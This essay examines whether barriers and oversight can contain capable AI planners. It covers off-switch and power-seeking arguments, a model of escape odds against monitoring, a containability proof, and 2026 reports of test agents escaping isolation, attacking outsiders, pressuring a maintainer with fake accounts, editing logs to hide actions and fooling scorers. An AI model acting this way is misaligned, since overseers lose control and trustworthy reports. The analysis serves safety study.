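*The Power of Intelligence*, an online forum post, questions the common assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. It considers a mind that has unlimited computing power but must still obey the laws of physics, because no lesser mind could do anything that such a mind could not. Gray accepts one limit of this kind, which is that all the computing power in the universe would not be enough to crack a 2,048-bit key for RSA, a common form of encryption, by brute force. This limit does not rule out finding a mathematical shortcut or asking someone who has the key.

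The need for experiments is a more practical limit. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. Developers had to test the cars on real roads, and safety limited how fast they could expand the tests. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy likewise requires trials on people, which societies will not let anyone speed up at will. Cegłowski had made a related point about childhood, that the first advanced AI would have only people to learn from and would have to learn at their pace.

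Gray replied that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years handles 100,000 visits. Britain's National Health Service handles roughly that many in 3.6 hours, so a program trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of practice. The AI Futures Project responded to the example of self-driving cars by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the cars took two decades because machines learned inefficiently, and no law of nature requires them to learn that way.

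These replies weaken the limit but don't remove it. Medical records cover only the treatments doctors chose, so they contain nothing about how patients respond to a drug that nobody has taken. The teenager has spent about 16 years seeing and moving before the first lesson. A more efficient learner would need fewer trials, but a five-year study of survival would still take five years.

In 2023 it was still natural to treat the lack of capable robot bodies and slow machine learning as separate hurdles. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave a 60% chance that cheap, good robots would exist by 2043 and a 40% chance that machines would learn faster than people, each assuming earlier steps had succeeded. Their forecast concerned AI that could do nearly all valuable work at the cost of human labor. They noted that cost and versatility would not matter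 for a catastrophe that a machine had to cause only once.

Physical limits are most reassuring about the wildest scenarios. Cegłowski mocks a passage in which Bostrom imagines tiny factories producing nerve gas from every square metre of the globe. Inventing and building such factories would take experiments, materials and time. But Sotos points out that a hostile superintelligence would not need new inventions if people had left dangerous existing systems unguarded. It would not need them to open a door either, because it could write to a locksmith, though it would have to pay and perhaps prove that the door was its own.

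## The case that a capable planner goes round the obstacle

The main objection to relying on doors is that a capable machine would compare many ways past a door, such as writing to a locksmith, and take one that nobody had blocked. Satellite navigation software does something similar on a small scale. It estimates the journey time along many sequences of roads and picks the fastest. When an accident closes a bridge, it drops every route that crosses the bridge and picks the fastest of the rest.

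A planner needs a model of the world to predict the results of its actions. It may search forward through sequences of actions or work backwards from its goal. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, requires neither method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He counts a system as a planner if people can predict its actions by treating it as one.

A planner's response to a ban is then fairly easy to predict in outline. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, considers a search that ranks some option *X* first. If the designers forbid *X*, the search moves to the next-best option, which may be the one most like *X* that the ban doesn't cover. Companies often do the same when a new law forbids a profitable practice, switching to one that barely complies. A comment on the forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy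 versus learning patches* gives an early example from computing. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko played a naval wargame, and after rule changes it repeatedly found a new strategy close to the old one. But Lenat worked alongside the program and gave himself about 60% of the credit for its victory.

### An oven behind a door

Suppose a program runs a laboratory's experiments through a robot arm on a bench, and its score is the number of samples it bakes. The staff have switched off a second oven in the next room until an engineer inspects it. The program would score more with both ovens running, so the staff have closed the door between the rooms to stop it from using the second one. The program could still get that oven running in at least four ways.

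| Route | Does the closed door remove it? | What else would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own arm reaches through the doorway to the switch | Yes | Moving the bench |
| Another machine, already in the next room, presses the switch on the program's instruction | No | Disconnecting the two machines |
| A paid helper with a key goes in and presses it | No | Giving the program no money, or the helper no key |
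| An operator presses it because the program has persuaded them that the inspection is over | No | A rule that operators must hear it from the engineer |

The door blocks only the arm, so to control the oven the staff have to close every other route or watch the ones they leave open, for example by reading the program's messages to contractors before they go out. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about much larger dangers. They write that blocking an essential step makes one pathway to catastrophe less likely, but that anyone judging the overall risk must also examine the alternatives.

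One barrier can still be enough if it blocks a step that all the routes share. All four routes end at the oven's switch, so an electrician can block them all by removing the oven's fuse. This is a better barrier than the door, and it costs less. But somebody can put the fuse back, so anyone able to do that becomes part of a new route. Many outcomes also have no single step that every route shares. To stop a secret recipe from leaving the building, for example, the staff would have to consider every message, memory stick and visitor.

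The staff have to find every open route, because the planner needs only one. But they also decide which routes exist, since they choose which machines are in the building, what the program is connected to and whether it has any money.

Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders scored for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, and neither team scored for touching an object. The hiders learned to block the way into their room. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get in anyway, and the hiders then learned to bring the ramp inside first and lock it there. In another layout, the seekers travelled on top of boxes until the hiders learned to lock every box and ramp in advance.

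In the hide-and-seek game, the hiders' walls worked only until the seekers learned to use a ramp, and the better defence was to take the ramp away. Carlsmith points out that this was a very simple world and that it isn't clear how much planning the players did. The players also had many rounds in which to learn and lost only points when they failed, whereas a machine behind a real door may have fewer chances.

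### Why an innocent aim is enough

The laboratory program could have a reason to use a second oven without resenting the staff, because its score counts samples and a second oven bakes more of them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about a chess robot at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot plays no chess while it is off, so actions that let someone turn it off rate very low by its own standard. It would also have reasons to acquire resources and copy itself.

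Omohundro's remark about barriers concerned attempts to stop a system from rewriting its own software. Designers could put the code out of reach, but if new code would serve the system's goals, "it will treat any barriers as problems to solve". If they instead made the system averse to changing itself, it might build a separate program to do the work. Omohundro thought it hopeless to block such moves one at a time. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that some adults in the audience had stood up and screamed at the argument about the off switch, but that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it.

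Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids the word, because people don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns even though doing so helps them with almost anything else they want to do. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include acquiring resources and, if the final goal extends some way into the future, staying in operation. Bostrom adds that software able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular machine, because a copy with the same goal can carry on.

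The best-known example is from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who described in Scientific American a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. In a debate quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, Russell reduced the point to a toy model. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee, a person may switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the person. If the person would stop the robot with probability *p*, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and with certainty if it presses the button, so it presses the button for any *p* above zero.

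The mathematics is right, but "however small" holds only if pressing the button carries no risk. Suppose that pressing it has a probability *q* of ruining the errand, perhaps because a colleague hears the noise and takes the robot away. Pressing is then worthwhile only if *p*, the chance of interruption, is greater than *q*. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of interruption would not press a button that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the errand. So the argument shows that a planner has some reason to remove an obstacle, but other reasons may outweigh it.

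Yann LeCun, Russell's opponent in the debate and then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. This does not refute Russell's reasoning, because LeCun expects designers to counteract the tendency, and Omohundro's definition allows for that. The dispute is about whether designers will succeed.

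### What a system needs before this applies

Chess programs have been far better than any human player for years, and none of them has tried to stop anyone from turning it off. This is consistent with Omohundro's example. The Arbital entry *You can't get the coffee if you're dead* explains that the argument applies only to a system that understands enough to connect its own shutdown with failing to get the coffee. A chess program's model of the world contains only a board and 32 pieces, so it cannot represent being turned off.

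Carlsmith sets out three conditions. The system must have *advanced capabilities*, meaning that it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It must do *agentic planning*, making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. And it must have *strategic awareness*, meaning that its model of the world can represent what it would gain from more power or resources. Carlsmith's test for awareness is whether the system could say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use the answer in its plans.

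AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but has no awareness of anything beyond the board. A thermostat doesn't plan at all. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is a planner in this sense only if it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own. The robot vacuum cleaner plans, but it can't take into account that its owner could carry it upstairs. The café program in Stockholm comes closer, because its planning takes into account what staff, suppliers and permits are for, but its capabilities are not advanced.

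The first condition is stricter than it needs to be for a door. Carlsmith was asking whether AI could disempower all of humanity, and a system needs less skill than that to get one door opened. He put the probability of disempowerment at about 5% by 2070, and later at more than 10%.

In February 2025 Carlsmith revised the conditions, and wrote that his earlier work had left the idea of an incentive too vague. A planner may have some reason to go round an obstacle and still do better by staying where it is, so the revised account compares a system's best way of breaking its restrictions with its best way of respecting them. The comparison depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, what success and failure would bring, what the system would have to do along the way, and how good its present position is. An employee who could hack the payroll faces the same comparison, and most choose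 not to. The system must also care about results in the world over a long enough period to use what it gains. A program with ten minutes to finish a task may have no time to benefit from more computing power.

Carlsmith thought in 2021 that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2025 he thought AI agents already met many of the conditions on planning and motivation, but he was much less sure about the incentives, even for systems far more intelligent than people.

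### The reply to "it has no body"

Three of the four routes to the oven use somebody else's body. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems without bodies could do the same on a larger scale. They could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money to pay for whatever else they needed. Gray had already made the point about hiring people, but for a single machine. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about AI systems in the same position.

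The comparison depends more on the number of AI copies than on their intelligence, and none of them would have to be cleverer than a capable person. Karnofsky assumes that the first system able to do any job a person can do remotely takes 10³⁰ computing operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year. That many copies would be equivalent to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

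The comparison with people on another planet is a good answer to the objection that AI has no body, because those people have no bodies on Earth either and few readers would call them harmless. It is weaker as a forecast. Karnofsky stipulates that the systems all work together against humanity, and leaves the question of why they would for later essays. The figures describe one possible future system and don't apply to a single program with an email account. The comparison also omits a large difference, since the people on the other planet have their own power supply, while AI systems run on computers that people own and can unplug. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the systems, but doubts that it would stop them.

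For the oven, none of these numbers are necessary. One helper with a key is enough.

### Two laboratories with the same lock

If a machine can try more than once, its chance of getting past a barrier depends on who is watching as well as on the barrier. Suppose that each attempt to get the second oven running succeeds with probability 5%. The staff catch 30% of attempts, and catching one ends the matter because they shut the program down for good. The other 65% fail without anyone noticing, and the program can try again. Call the probability that it eventually succeeds *P*. After an unnoticed failure the program is back where it started, so

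*P* = 0.05 + 0.65*P*

and *P* is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%. Now take a laboratory with the same lock and the same program, where the staff catch only 1% of attempts. By the same reasoning *P* is 0.05/0.06, or about 83%. The barrier is equally strong in both laboratories, and the whole difference comes from oversight.

In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and the staff catch it with probability *c*, then

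*P* = *s* / (*s* + *c*)

so only the ratio between the two matters. To get its risk down to 14% without catching more attempts, the second laboratory would need a lock that was 30 times harder to get past. If nobody is watching, *c* is zero and the program is certain to succeed in the end, however good the lock, unless the lock is perfect. If the lock is perfect, *s* is zero and nobody needs to watch. People who think a barrier is enough by itself are in effect claiming that *s* is zero for every route.

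The figures are only illustrative, and the formula relies on the strong assumptions that the odds never change, that the program can try as often as it likes, and that the staff can stop any attempt they catch. Limiting the number of attempts makes a large difference.

| Attempts allowed | Eventual success if staff catch 30% | Eventual success if staff catch 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 13% | 22% |
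| 20 | 14% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 14% | 83% |

If the program gets only one attempt, catching failures makes no difference, and its chance of success depends only on the lock. The odds may also change between attempts. If the staff improved the lock after every failure, so that the chance of success halved each time from 5%, the program's total chance could never exceed 10%, the sum of 5% + 2.5% + 1.25% and so on. But the staff would first have to notice the failures. A planner that learned from its failures would instead raise its chance with each attempt.

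More capable systems may change both numbers at once. Carlsmith compares an AI system to a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. Bob's employer pays him for his work, keeps him out of the company's bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. In the formula, keeping Bob out of the account lowers *s*, and the chance of exposure is *c*. Bob might get into the account anyway if he were better at hacking, and he would have less reason to be honest if he were better at avoiding detection.

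Oversight can therefore prevent attempts as well as interrupt them. Suppose success is worth 1 to the program, getting caught is worth 0 and carrying on with a single oven is worth 0.5. Unlimited attempts are worth about 0.14 in the first laboratory, so the program does better by carrying on with a single oven, but they are worth about 0.83 in the second, so it does better by trying. Oversight deters the program only if the program has a roughly accurate estimate of how closely the staff are watching and has something to lose.

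### Routes a planner cannot or will not take

However clever it is, a planner cannot use a route that doesn't exist. In tic-tac-toe, someone who forbids the centre square can check all the others and confirm that none of them serves the same purpose. *Nearest unblocked strategy* acknowledges this and predicts trouble only where there are too many possibilities for anyone to check. It proposes restricting a system to a list of approved strategies, rather than allowing anything that nobody has forbidden. A laboratory can often do this, for example by allowing the program to send four commands to one arm and nothing else. The drawback is that the program can no longer find a better method that nobody expected, which is much of the reason for using a capable planner.

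Carlsmith also warns that "better than human" does not mean "able to do anything". A system that is good at hacking still has to get past the defences in use at the time, and people may use other AI systems to help watch it.

A planner may also miss a route that exists, because its search never reaches it or because its model of the world leaves out a contractor who has a key. This ignorance protects people from many current systems, but it is hard to rely on because nobody can easily list what a large model knows. Carlsmith notes that a sophisticated system might infer something important from information its designers thought harmless.

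The objection that a planner may have no reason to leave is harder to answer. *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines Omohundro's argument, observes that many intelligent people choose not to pursue high-powered careers or improve their minds. Either AI systems would differ from these people, or the supposed drives are less general than Omohundro thought. Carlsmith replies that circumstances explain much of human restraint. Most people don't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This reply supports the case for physical barriers more than Carlsmith intended, because a barrier that a planner could get past may still hold it if getting past takes more effort than it is worth.

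A system can also have the wrong aim without seeking more power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. That could do serious harm, but the system does not try to stop people from correcting it. Designers might build planners that never consider breaking out. They might also build planners that accept interruption because the 'planners' are unsure what people want, an approach that Russell and colleagues have studied, according to the Future of Life Institute. Training already penalises bad behaviour that trainers see, and Carlsmith thinks it might be enough. But a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that trainers would detect.

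The same difficulty arises in showing that a particular machine has no tendency to leave. If the program tried to leave ten times in the laboratory that catches 1% of attempts, there would still be a more than 90% chance that the staff caught none of them.

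## The case for barriers as one safeguard among several

A barrier that a capable planner might get past can still be worth having, because it keeps working when people's judgement, or the machine's, fails. People who take this view want cages, locked doors and no network connection, but they also want someone watching and a machine with acceptable aims.

### Cages, zones and brakes

Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, explains that physical barriers suited factories because an industrial arm repeated a fixed program, so engineers could map everywhere it would reach and put a cage or a laser tripwire around that space. The robots now entering homes and hospitals run on foundation models, the same kind of internet-trained AI that powers chatbots. When asked to clean up a spill, the model interprets the room, infers what the person wants and plans on the spot. Barez, who works on AI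 safety at Oxford, argues that nobody can build a cage around a machine whose behaviour "emerges in real time".

A strong enough steel cage will hold a robot no matter how it plans. But factory cages worked by keeping people away from the robot arm, and a robot that looks after patients has to be near them. Engineers can't replace the cage with a list of forbidden movements either. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and the flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

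Barez and colleagues tested whether the safety training of the underlying models could replace the cage. The robots refused openly violent commands but accepted dangerous ones when the researchers disguised the purpose. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for a bomb. The same model makes the plan and is supposed to refuse it if it is dangerous, so a request that misleads one function can mislead the other. Barez therefore wants protection that does not depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

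A zone is more complicated than a cage because it moves with the person, so a sensor has to find the person first and might mistake a child under a blanket for bedding. It is still a better safeguard than the model's own judgement. Detecting a body is a much narrower task than understanding a situation, engineers can test it separately, and a cleverly worded request has no effect on it. But a zone would not have helped with the robot dog, because a robot can pick out a crowd for a bomber from across the street.

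### The price of isolation

Complete isolation would avoid these problems. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes a superintelligent machine inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The machine can't hurt anyone there, but it is also useless because nobody can consult it. To get any use from it, its keepers have to open a channel, which also gives the machine a way to affect the outside world. Answers displayed on a screen can influence whoever reads them, and a connection for downloading software also carries requests out.

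Some channels carry very little information. A sealed system that may answer only ten yes-or-no questions a day can send at most ten bits a day. A page of 2,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 32 symbols, contains 10,000 bits, so the system would need almost three years to send it. That makes it very hard for the system to talk a guard into anything. But even a narrow channel can carry an important answer. If one of the ten questions is whether a reactor is safe to restart, a single false "yes" could cause a disaster.

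People who isolate an AI system can also combine isolation with other measures. Alfonseca and colleagues summarise Bostrom's list of ways to limit what a system can do: restrict its sensors and means of acting, make it depend on rewards that people control, give it inferior hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down automatically. Bostrom thought each had weaknesses, and that even a minimal communication channel could not be guaranteed safe.

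### A perfect test for harmful programs

Instead of isolating a system, its operators could check everything it is about to run and allow only what is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no test can do this perfectly for every program. Their proof builds on the *halting problem*, the problem of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

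Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. In the usual modern version of the argument, we suppose that somebody has such a procedure. They could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The prediction is wrong either way, so the procedure can't exist.

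The proof about harm then takes six steps.

1. Suppose that a perfect test exists. For every program *R* and input *D*, *Harm*(*R*, *D*) gives a correct answer, in a finite time, to whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with any input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever finishes, does something that certainly harms people.
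4. If *T* stops, *HaltHarm* goes on to the harmful action. If *T* runs forever, *HaltHarm* never gets there. So *HaltHarm* harms people exactly when *T* stops.
5. Apply the test to *HaltHarm*, without running it. The answer "harmful" means that *T* stops, and "harmless" means that *T* runs forever.
6. The test would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so there is no perfect test.

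Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine could simulate any other program and that its input would be the state of the world, which may be arbitrarily complex. They call a machine *containable* if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They conclude that a superintelligent machine is not containable, because that strategy would need the perfect test.

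Tiny programs known as busy beavers show how hard it is in practice to tell whether a program will ever stop. They run on a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Among all the machines of a given size that eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on the tape. The best five-state machine known in 2016 stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved whether about 40 others of that size ever stop. One six-state machine wrote more than 10^18,267 marks, so nobody could find out whether it stops by watching it run. Any program of practical use is far larger than these.

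### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single test that is right about all programs and inputs, but people can still show that a particular program is harmless on a particular input. For example, anyone can quickly check that a program that prints the date and stops is harmless. More work sometimes resolves harder cases. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the remaining five-state machines and confirmed that the record-holder was the busy beaver, even though the general problem remains unsolvable.

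Engineers already prove that some restricted programs behave correctly, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this can't work for superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a general programming language and the whole world as its input. Their point about language is weak, since a language that can express every program can also express simple ones, and the builders choose which to write. Their point about the world is stronger, because proving that a program that sends messages to people is safe would require predicting what those people will do. Their proof avoids this difficulty by treating harm as a labelled instruction inside the program, though real harm has no such label.

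Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program running on it must either stop or repeat an earlier state, and in principle someone could check which. This helps little in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states.

A more useful way around the theorem is to accept a test that refuses any program it can't clear. The crudest version refuses everything. A better one simulates each program for up to an hour, approves those that finish harmlessly, and refuses the rest, including a harmless program that needs two hours. The proof allows such tests. It implies only that a test that always gives an answer and never approves a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones, because the theorem rules out a perfect test. Isolation has the same drawback, since it blocks some harmless actions along with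 harmful ones.

A strategy that blocks some harmless actions can still block harmful ones, just as an airport that confiscates harmless bottles of water can still keep out liquid explosives. Alfonseca and colleagues would not call an AI *containable* by such a strategy, because they require the strategy to let every harmless action through. Most people would use the word more loosely.

The theorem also does not apply to barriers in the strict sense. A missing network connection blocks harmful and harmless programs alike, so nobody has to predict which is which. The proof is a good reason not to rely entirely on a perfect checker, but it does not justify removing barriers.

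### Three incidents in 2026

Real walls have other weaknesses. In 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents had attacked real outsiders during tests of their hacking skills, although no person had told them to. All three had switched off some of the usual protections to measure what the models could do. They differed in how they meant to keep the agents away from the outside world.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which the test instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Everyone relied on that barrier, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public collection, and 15 outside systems installed it.

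Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same results without the task history, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic also found that the models were reckless, in that they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. One model stopped its attack when it worked out that the target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

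Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. This strongly supports barriers, but someone also has to check that the systems are actually disconnected, because the barrier had been absent for months without anyone noticing. One incident dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of roughly 141,000 records had missed it.

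The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had isolated its agents from its own internal systems, and according to its *Incident Report*, no agent tried to break through that barrier. But the testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a skilled human attacker could do. The testers relied on the models' training, rather than a barrier, to keep the agents from attacking outsiders.

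An agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the worst case. Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

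AISI attributed the deception to the model's pursuit of its task. But unlike the models in Anthropic's four incidents, this one tried to conceal what it had done. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation. Starting just before the model submitted the code, they added evidence to its notes that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 went ahead in every run they observed, although when asked separately it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction made a large difference, but a 12% failure rate is too high to rely on it alone.

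Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning" aimed at completing the task. They are cautious about this because their evidence is largely what the model wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Their wider experiment contains better evidence for barriers. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. In the other runs, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as an account it could not open. So in many of these runs, an ordinary obstacle stopped the model when its training had not. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the model might attack more often where attacking is easier. Several newer models attacked rarely or never, and mostly gave the limits of the task or the risk of harm as their reason. But some of them also suspected much more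 often that they were being tested, so their restraint may not carry over to real work.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got past a real barrier. In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that did have access. OpenAI had left this channel open to make the agents more useful. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to get out.

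OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the security team responded to an outage on 5 July by closing a known weakness, and later rebuilt the service, but that by 8 July the agents had found another way to reach the internet. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public.

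OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's July statement had said that they wanted the test solutions. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A few refused to take part, but the attack went ahead without them.

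At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some false entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because a false record can mislead a person just as well. The investigators relied heavily on AI models, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the material, and they could not rule out subtler tampering.

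In all three incidents, the investigators traced the behaviour to the assigned task, and none found that a model had freedom as its goal. That fits the argument that a harmless goal is enough to make a planner treat a barrier as an obstacle. But the incidents all come from hacking tests, so they provide little evidence of how often agents would behave this way in routine work such as bookkeeping.

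### Safeguards that fail together

Sienicki and Sienicki treat control as a property of the whole arrangement around a system. In their account, it combines the ability of developers, governments, other institutions and technical tools to work out what AI systems might do, and to watch, restrict or stop them. They write this capacity at time *t* as *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), the consequential capabilities of AI systems as *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*), and the gap between them as

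*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

If capabilities grow faster than control, the gap widens. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that neither quantity has an agreed unit, that a widening gap may still leave people with enough control, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. People therefore can't use the formula to decide when to worry, but it does explain how an unchanged safeguard can become inadequate. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

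Adding safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if a single cause also disables all three at once one time in fifty, the chance that all three fail rises to about 1 in 48. A fourth safeguard vulnerable to the same cause would barely lower that chance, while one that fails one time in ten for unrelated reasons would lower the chance of total failure to about 1 in 480.

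Anthropic found a shared weakness of this kind when it tested whether AI monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed. The same biased reasoning that led to the attack would therefore also have defeated the oversight, but it would have had no effect on a disconnected cable. Monitors that watched the model live and could block its actions reliably caught the behaviour.

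The people running a test can also be the common cause of several safeguards failing. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. According to OpenAI, the improved version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tests also left out the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. In later experiments, these could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. The decision to measure the models' full abilities had removed several safeguards together, leaving the barrier as almost the only one.

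The safeguards that other people supplied worked better for AISI. The maintainer who rejected the code provided oversight. A member of the public who suspected that the code was harmful used a barrier, opening it in a sealed environment built for that purpose. Neither person knew about the test. AISI describes the margin of safety as narrow in several cases, because it depended on people's vigilance, and argues that containment should hold even if a model tests its limits.

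A barrier that a system eventually gets past can still help the people watching, because they can notice the failed attempts, as in the laboratory with the second oven. The strain on OpenAI's software service caused an outage a week before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The security team investigated, but its leaders did not know that the agents were communicating with each other, and the tests resumed. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

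## Whether doors and stairs still stop robots

In February 2018 the American company Boston Dynamics posted a video called *Hey Buddy, Can You Give Me a Hand?* A four-legged robot walks up to a closed door and stops, because it has no arm. A second robot, with an arm, comes round the corner, turns the handle, pulls the door open and holds it while the first walks through.

The video shows a robot getting through one door once. It doesn't show how many attempts the company made or how much a person helped. Boston Dynamics posted a second video a week later, in which a man with a hockey stick tries to keep the robot away from the handle. The company explained that an operator out of shot had driven the robot to the door and pointed its hand at the handle before it continued on its own.

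Since then, several laboratories have adopted doors as a standard test and published their robots' failure rates, which are much better evidence than a video.

### From the handle to the far side

Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* that a door is a good test of a humanoid because the robot has to do more than work the handle. It also has to place its feet so that its arm can reach while its body stays clear of the door. Many doors have a spring closer, so one push is not enough, and the door may swing back against the robot's side as it walks through.

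Pull doors are harder than push doors because the robot stands where the door needs to swing. The institute's robot, Alex, took 45 seconds to get through one. It spent 12 seconds walking up to it, 4 releasing the latch, 15 pulling the door clear of its own body and 14 walking through. In 2021 an older robot needed 106 seconds for a pull door.

### Humanoids at the door

DoorMan, a program from Nvidia and several universities that runs a Unitree G1 robot, may have the highest published success rate for a humanoid going all the way through unfamiliar doors. Xue, He and colleagues describe in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) how they trained it entirely in simulation, on doors with random sizes, hinges, latches, colours and lighting. In simulated tests, the full version got through 81% of pull doors, compared with 5% for a version trained without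 any visual variation.

The researchers then tried the robot on real doors that it had not trained on. Some had levers to push or pull, and others had push bars. The robot started a metre in front of each door and had to reach a point a metre beyond the frame. It succeeded 83% of the time. People steering the same robot with a virtual-reality headset succeeded 80% of the time if they had more than three months of full-time practice, and 60% if they had less than a day.

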